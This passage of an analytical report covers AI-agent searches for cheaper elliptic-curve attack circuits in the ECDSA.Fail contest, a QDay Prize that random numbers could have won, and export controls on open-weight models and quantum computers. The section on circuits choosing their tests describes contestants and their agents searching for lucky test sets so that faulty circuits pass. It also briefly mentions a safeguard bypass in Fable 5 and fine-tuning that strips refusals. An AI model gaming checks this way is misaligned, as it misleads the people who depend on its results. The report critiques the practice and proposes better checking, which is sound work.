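Most accepted changes were small. The team classified 400 of them by their main purpose and found that 244 removed unnecessary work, often by shortening a calculation to the digits that could affect the answer. Only two replaced the underlying algorithm. Structural changes were rarer but tended to bring much larger reductions, and agents then spent weeks finding further savings that each new design made possible.

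People mostly decided what to work on. They chose between using fewer qubits and using fewer gates, pointed agents to useful papers, and noticed when a search had stalled. Sometimes they told an agent to rebuild part of a circuit even though this would temporarily worsen the score. An agent that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned the new design too early.

Contestants often ran several agents at once, each testing a single idea in its own copy of the code, and had models from different companies review one another's conclusions. They kept notes on the conditions under which each idea had failed, so that an agent could try it again if those conditions changed. Other agents watched the leaderboard and worked out what rivals had done. When progress stopped, a different contestant often restarted it, which would have been harder if everyone had kept their circuits private.

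The clearest case of agents helping to produce a new structure came after July 26. Division usually involves repeatedly comparing two long numbers and sometimes swapping them, which takes many operations in a quantum circuit. A new "ping-pong" method updates the numbers in turn and uses only their last two binary digits to determine whether to add or subtract. A person and AI agents developed it together by combining two known ideas. It used 171 more qubits than the circuit it replaced but 26 percent fewer Toffoli gates, which lowered the score by 15 percent.

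The contest can't show how much of the progress depended on AI. No group worked without agents for comparison, contestants chose their own tools and budgets, and most failed private attempts were not recorded. One contestant trained a smaller model on examples of good circuits, but its performance soon levelled off. The team suggests that for this task, letting an agent use tools and learn from the checker's feedback may matter more than training a specialized model.

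*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that language models can find good designs. The team, from Harvard and Anthropic, had models propose circuits for eight tasks while a separate program checked and scored them. In seven tasks, the resulting circuits needed fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than the best known circuits. In the eighth, the search found a new way to do the kind of division that accounts for most of a point addition. A small team did this without a public contest, so a private group trying to improve an attack could presumably use the same approach.

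### Circuits that could choose their tests

As with Google's proof, any change to a circuit produced a new set of tests. Contestants could change a circuit without affecting its calculation, for instance by flipping a qubit twice. The contest's code allowed about 281 trillion (2⁴⁸) such variations.

The best July circuit passed all its tests, but on 100,000 independently chosen inputs it failed 0.192 percent of the time. With an unselected set of 9,024 tests, it would fail about 17 on average. Its chance of passing them all is

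(1 − 0.00192)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1 in 34 million.

A computer can search through that many variations, so contestants could remove gates that mattered only for rare inputs, then look for a set of tests that happened to avoid those inputs. An error rate of 1 percent would still have been far too high to hide.

The contest allowed circuits with small error rates, and the published designs by Google and Schrottenloher also tolerate occasional failures. A lucky set of tests could also lower the score because some inputs cause a circuit to run fewer Toffoli gates. About half of the changes the team audited included a search for new tests, and this search was the main change in 19 of the 400 classified changes.

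To find out how much this mattered, the team tested 42 circuits from different stages of the contest on the same 50,000 inputs. For a single addition, the improvement was nearly as large after allowing for errors. Over 28 additions, the errors accumulate, and some apparent improvements shrank or became losses.

Trail of Bits got impossible circuits past Google's checking program by exploiting bugs that a patch could remove. The contest's checker worked as intended, but contestants could still do better by using computing power to find favourable tests. Contestants in an open contest will find whatever the checker rewards, and with more than 100 people and their agents looking, they will probably find it quickly.

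Under a better rule, the organisers would draw the tests at random after each submission, allow a stated error rate, and divide the score by the measured success rate. They could then publish the tests so that anyone could repeat the check. Luck would help much less, although circuits that exploited knowledge of the second point would still have an advantage.

### A prize that random numbers could have won

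A poor checker can also make a contest's result almost meaningless. The QDay Prize offered one bitcoin, worth about $77,000 in April 2026, to whoever used Shor's algorithm to break the largest elliptic-curve key on an existing quantum computer. The winner broke a 15-bit key on a publicly available machine. The organisers, Project 11, called this a 512-fold advance on the previous demonstration.

The programmer Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got results he couldn't tell apart from the originals, as Gidney (2026) recounts in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*. The winning circuit seemed to be correct, but today's machines make roughly one error in every thousand gates, and the problem was small enough to solve by luck.

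A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values. An ordinary computer turns each quantum result into a guess at the private key and checks that guess against the public key. With 100,000 random guesses, it has about a 95 percent chance of finding the key. Random guessing has practically no chance against the 256-bit keys that protect Bitcoin, so a quantum computer would have to improve the odds.

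Gidney had warned the organisers about this in 2025, when they invited him to enter. He had also published a joke paper that year in which he "factored" every number up to 255 with a quantum computer and did just as well with a random number generator. The organisers promised to disqualify such tricks, but their judges evidently didn't make the comparison with random numbers that would have caught this one.

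The organisers at first defended the award. Three independent physics experts had judged the entries against rules set in advance, and the organisers thought the winner had advanced what people could do on public hardware. Gidney replied that the same program would have succeeded in 1996, when there were hardly any quantum computers, so the result couldn't measure progress since then. The organisers accepted his criticism the day after he published it and began looking for other ways to measure quantum attacks in public.

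Running the program once with random numbers would have been an easy and decisive control. The prize could then have gone only to an entry in which the quantum computer did clearly better than chance. With today's hardware there might have been no winner, but that would at least have given people accurate information about the state of the technology. Gidney supports public benchmarks of quantum attacks, but says he doesn't know how to design a useful one yet.

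ECDSA.Fail was much better designed than the prize because it judged circuits rather than today's quantum computers. An ordinary computer can check a point addition at full size, so contestants didn't have to work on a scaled-down version. They could choose among test sets, but this distorted the scores only slightly for a single addition, whereas the prize's weak point left no evidence that the quantum computer had helped.

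### Who benefits from a cheaper attack?

Nobody can use the contest's circuits to steal coins today. Even the 813-qubit version needs far more logical qubits than Magne, the machine planned for 2027, which is to have 50. The contest team stresses that its circuits aren't a complete attack and don't include error correction. It says it published them to support reproducible research, help people assess the risk and encourage a timely move to post-quantum cryptography.

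That defence is reasonable but short. The paper doesn't discuss whether the circuits might help an attacker once a large enough machine exists, or whether the contest should stop at some point. The limits it describes are also temporary, since the team says its next step is a complete version of the attack.

Many of the people involved work in the blockchain industry, at organisations including Eigen Labs, StarkWare, Theta Labs and the Ethereum Foundation. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation helped organise the contest and co-authored Google's paper. The contest paper lists these affiliations but has no statement of competing interests. The companies' interests could conflict, because an early warning helps them protect their networks, but a panic could reduce the value of the coins they depend on. Anyone can rerun the checker on the published circuits, so these interests are a bigger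 concern for how the team presents the results than for the qubit and gate counts.

Planners gain a more realistic idea of how quickly estimates can fall. If the number of logical qubits in the best machines doubled every 18 months, an attack that needed 893 logical qubits instead of 1,175 would be possible about seven months sooner, provided someone could adapt the smaller circuit to the fast attack. A bank that needs five years to replace its cryptography has to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet, because it can't wait for each new estimate and adjust its deadline by a few months.

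Like Google's design, a ready-made circuit would mainly help criminals who rent a quantum computer, once large enough machines exist. A government able to build such a machine could probably organise a similar search in private, and other researchers published more efficient designs in the same months anyway.

For now, the contest seems to have helped planners more than attackers, but it only helps those who act on the results. Blockchain companies could use the same method more directly for defence, for example by holding a contest to make post-quantum signatures faster to verify. A program can easily measure speed, but checking that a faster version is still secure is much harder, and contestants would have a strong incentive to exploit gaps in the security check.

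## What can governments restrict after publication?

Governments can't recall the weights of GLM-5.3 or the circuits from ECDSA.Fail, because they don't know who has copies. They can still restrict what people need to use the files, such as chips, hosting services and quantum computers, and regulate the next release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Good chokepoints are harder to find in AI than in quantum computing, because there are far more AI chips than quantum computers.

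### Why published files mostly escape export law

American export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send any of these abroad, or to share controlled knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States. But the Export Administration Regulations exclude most published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The main exception is encryption software, but even then a developer who publishes source code usually only has to notify the government.

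The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, kept to this principle when it first tried to control model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not for the weights of open ones. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to one foreign partner, but not to release them to the whole world. The bureau announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and it formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026.

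Congress or the department could require a licence before publication, but courts might block the requirement. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is uncertain whether that reasoning covers model weights, since people don't read them for ideas. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not weights are speech. That seems sensible, since American courts have long required officials who license speech to decide quickly and allow a prompt appeal to a judge. A licensing requirement would still bind only developers within reach of American law.

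### The order that switched off two models

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

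Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It sends such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific buyers in China, but the legal site Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, it was also the first time the United States had put export controls on a leading AI model rather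 than on the chips that run it.

The order's legal basis is debatable. Users of a hosted model receive its answers, while the weights stay on the company's machines. If answering a question counts as exporting the model, other online services could face similar orders. Mayer Brown warned of uncertainty for the whole cloud industry.

By the end of June the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the letter, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. The essay argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. This is plausible, but the government may also have lifted the order because it got the safeguards it wanted. The episode did little to settle whether access to a hosted model is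 an export.

The government could act this quickly only because the models were closed. Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open-weight models at almost the same time, and the government could not have switched those off with a similar letter.

### Chips and rented computers

A government can stop a shipment of chips, and nobody can train or run a large model without chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to prevent this.

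The US Commerce Department's rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Data centres that already provided this much power have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department fears that buyers there will divert them.

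"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is plenty for running a model such as Kimi K3, which fits on 18 H100s. But training a new model with 10²⁵ operations would take 760 H100s about a year at 40 percent of their maximum speed, and the leading developers use far more computing power than that.

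The rule therefore mainly restricts the training of future Chinese models. It hardly affects running an existing model. A criminal who needs eight chips to run GLM-5.3 can rent them and stay far below the limit. The rule also cannot restrict chips made in China, or American chips that are already there and used by their owners.

American chip policy has also changed direction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to get a licence to sell China the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May the bureau reminded exporters that sales to Chinese companies' offices abroad also need a licence (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

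People disagree about whether chip controls have worked. An essay on the legal site Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. It also cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, although that may reflect their price more than their ability. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, but there is no way to test this.

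Chip controls could delay a Chinese model and also make its developer more likely to publish its weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the model for them.

Governments can also watch for large training runs. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models, but the proposal never took effect. Such reports would help because they would arrive before the weights exist, when governments can still stop any copies from being made.

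### The AI Act's lighter rules for open models

The European Union regulates release through its AI Act, which applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. Developers of general-purpose models must normally

- write technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

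The first two duties don't apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. This standard is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it doesn't require the full training code or detailed information about the training data. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a developer loses the exemption if large users must get a separate commercial licence, so Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify. GLM-5.2 meets the licence condition because it is released under the MIT licence.

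The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can contest it. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per active weight for each token, so Amazon's Ergo, which uses 55 billion weights at a time, would exceed the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens. Some developers already train on more than that. The strongest open models therefore probably don't qualify for the exemption, while small ones do.

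Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After an order to withdraw an open model, the developer could take down its download page and ask hosts to do the same, but private copies would keep working. Fines are a serious threat to Amazon, which earns a great deal in Europe, but less of a threat to a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away and has little European income.

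The Act also does little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. A much lower threshold would cover these people, but it would burden thousands of harmless projects that adapt a model to a language or a trade.

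### Can Washington keep Chinese models out?

In July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Americans generally need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a listed company, but they are still free to download what it publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still trained and released GLM-5.3. Axios reported in August that the administration also appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models themselves, weeks after the industry's open letter urged it not to.

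A stricter rule could forbid American companies from hosting or using Chinese models. It would affect ordinary businesses far more than criminals, who can download the files from a server abroad. A small hospital that obeyed the ban would lose a cheap tool for checking its software, while its attackers could keep using the models.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring the same safety testing for risky models from any country instead of a ban. This is fairer than a ban and focuses on what a model can do. But Z.ai can publish weights from Beijing without American testing, so the requirement would have to apply to American hosts, which could offer only models that had passed. Chinese developers who want American customers would then have a reason to submit to the tests, but the requirement wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model that failed.

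Laws against harmful conduct apply whichever model someone uses. Breaking into a computer, for example, is a crime with or without AI. The Take It Down Act, an American law from 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies equally to images from open and closed models, because it targets the person who posts the image and the site that shows it. But these laws help only after the harm has begun, and police have to catch the offender, which is especially hard when hackers work from countries that won't hand them over.

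### China wants openness and control

The Chinese government has more direct power over the supply of open models than the US government or the European Union, because most of the leading developers are in China. On July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers took this as a promise that open model releases would continue.

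Webster thinks they read too much into one line of Xi's speech. Openness was the first of four principles in the speech, and the second called for awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Xi also asked for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

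He infers from the Chinese government's inaction that it found the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since it could have stopped them. The government has reasons to favor such releases, because open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut American companies' prices.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind. The best models need expensive hardware, developers build some political limits into the weights, and China closely monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. About two weeks after he made that argument in mid-August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a much better hacking model than GLM-5.2. The government allowed that release too, which suggests that its limit is higher or that it hasn't set one.

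Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. China's Ministry of Commerce has since said it will add 40 products, some in AI, to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. Registration suits goods that pass through customs better than files that anyone can download. If Beijing stopped open releases, however, the supply of new open models would shrink quickly.

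### Which quantum computers need an export licence?

The main American controls on quantum computers date from September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) set thresholds that combine the number of physical qubits with the error rate of the C-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit if another is 1:

| Working, connected physical qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error rate is at or below |
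|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The permitted error rate rises with size because a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them. The lowest threshold is 34 qubits, which a single large server can simulate with 275 gigabytes of memory. The bureau set it that low to control engineering skill, since a company that can build 34 qubits with such low error rates may be closer to a powerful machine than one with hundreds of poor qubits. The thresholds therefore cover machines far too small to break cryptography. Google's estimate for its attack was just under 500,000 physical qubits, about 250 times the number at which every machine needs a licence.

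The controls also cover parts and materials, such as chips and amplifiers that work close to absolute zero, and specially purified silicon. The bureau normally approves exports to close allies and refuses them to countries such as China and Russia. Countries with equivalent controls can get these items without individual licences. The first countries listed for this exemption were Western European allies, Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

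Most open quantum software falls outside these controls, which apply to software specially designed for developing or producing qubit chips and control equipment. Qiskit and Cirq, for example, are for programming a finished machine. KQCircuits, which engineers use to design superconducting chips, comes much closer to that definition, but its code is public, so the general exclusion for published software should cover it. Published hardware designs should be excluded too. A laboratory anywhere can download Open Quantum Design's plans for an ion trap, but may need a licence to import the parts.

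The law can't restrict knowledge once it is public, so officials have to persuade companies not to publish it. *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, American officials and lawmakers warned quantum executives to guard critical secrets.

Europe adopted controls more slowly. Countries usually agree on export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, but Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, wrote national lists, and in 2025 the EU added quantum computers to its common list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Britain scheduled an update to its controls for December 2025. Crowell & Moring (2025) describes both the EU and British changes.

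The European quantum industry group QuIC wants faster export licensing and a standing authorisation for exports to friendly countries that covers South Korea. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, notes that QuIC gives no data on how long licences take. Without that data, it is hard to tell whether the controls are a serious obstacle or a nuisance.

### Foreign researchers

Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export to that person's country, even if both work in the same American laboratory. The 2024 rule could therefore have required a licence for every Chinese, Russian or Iranian scientist working on controlled quantum technology in the United States. The bureau decided this would be "devastating" to progress, since temporary residents earn more than half of American degrees in the field.

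Employers may instead share the technology with these scientists if they report each year who has access and tell the bureau within 30 days of one of them leaving. The bureau can still require a licence for a particular person. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, expected it to use the reports to decide later whether to tighten the rule (Zhang, 2024, *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*).

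Scientists were divided. Carl Williams, a consultant who used to work at NIST, welcomed the coordination with allies but said the reporting would be a heavy burden for startups, which rarely have their own export lawyers. Kate Timmerman of the Chicago Quantum Exchange, a research partnership, thought the bureau had taken care not to obstruct research and international collaboration.

A newer proposal from the White House budget office worries American scientists more. It would bar them from using federal funds to collaborate with China in any field, and the office had planned to start in December 2026. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments. About 88 percent of the comments analyzed were negative,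 though some may not be about China, because the proposal would also give political appointees more say over grants. If the rule took effect, an American physicist could still read a Chinese team's published code but couldn't use a federal grant to improve it with them.

### Why hardware limits work better in quantum computing

Someone refused access to one AI host can find another, or run a smaller model on a laptop. But a published quantum attack cannot be used without a large quantum computer, so governments could require the few owners of such machines to check their customers and refuse to run attacks on cryptography, with little burden on other users. This would require new rules, because the 2024 controls cover the export of machines, parts and know-how but have no entry for renting time on a quantum computer that stays in the United States, and the November 2026 rule on remote access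 covers only AI chips.

Export controls can also make amplifiers, cooling equipment and purified silicon harder to get, which can slow a country that wants to build its own quantum computer. They can't stop a government willing to spend years making these things at home, and that government would then control its own machine.
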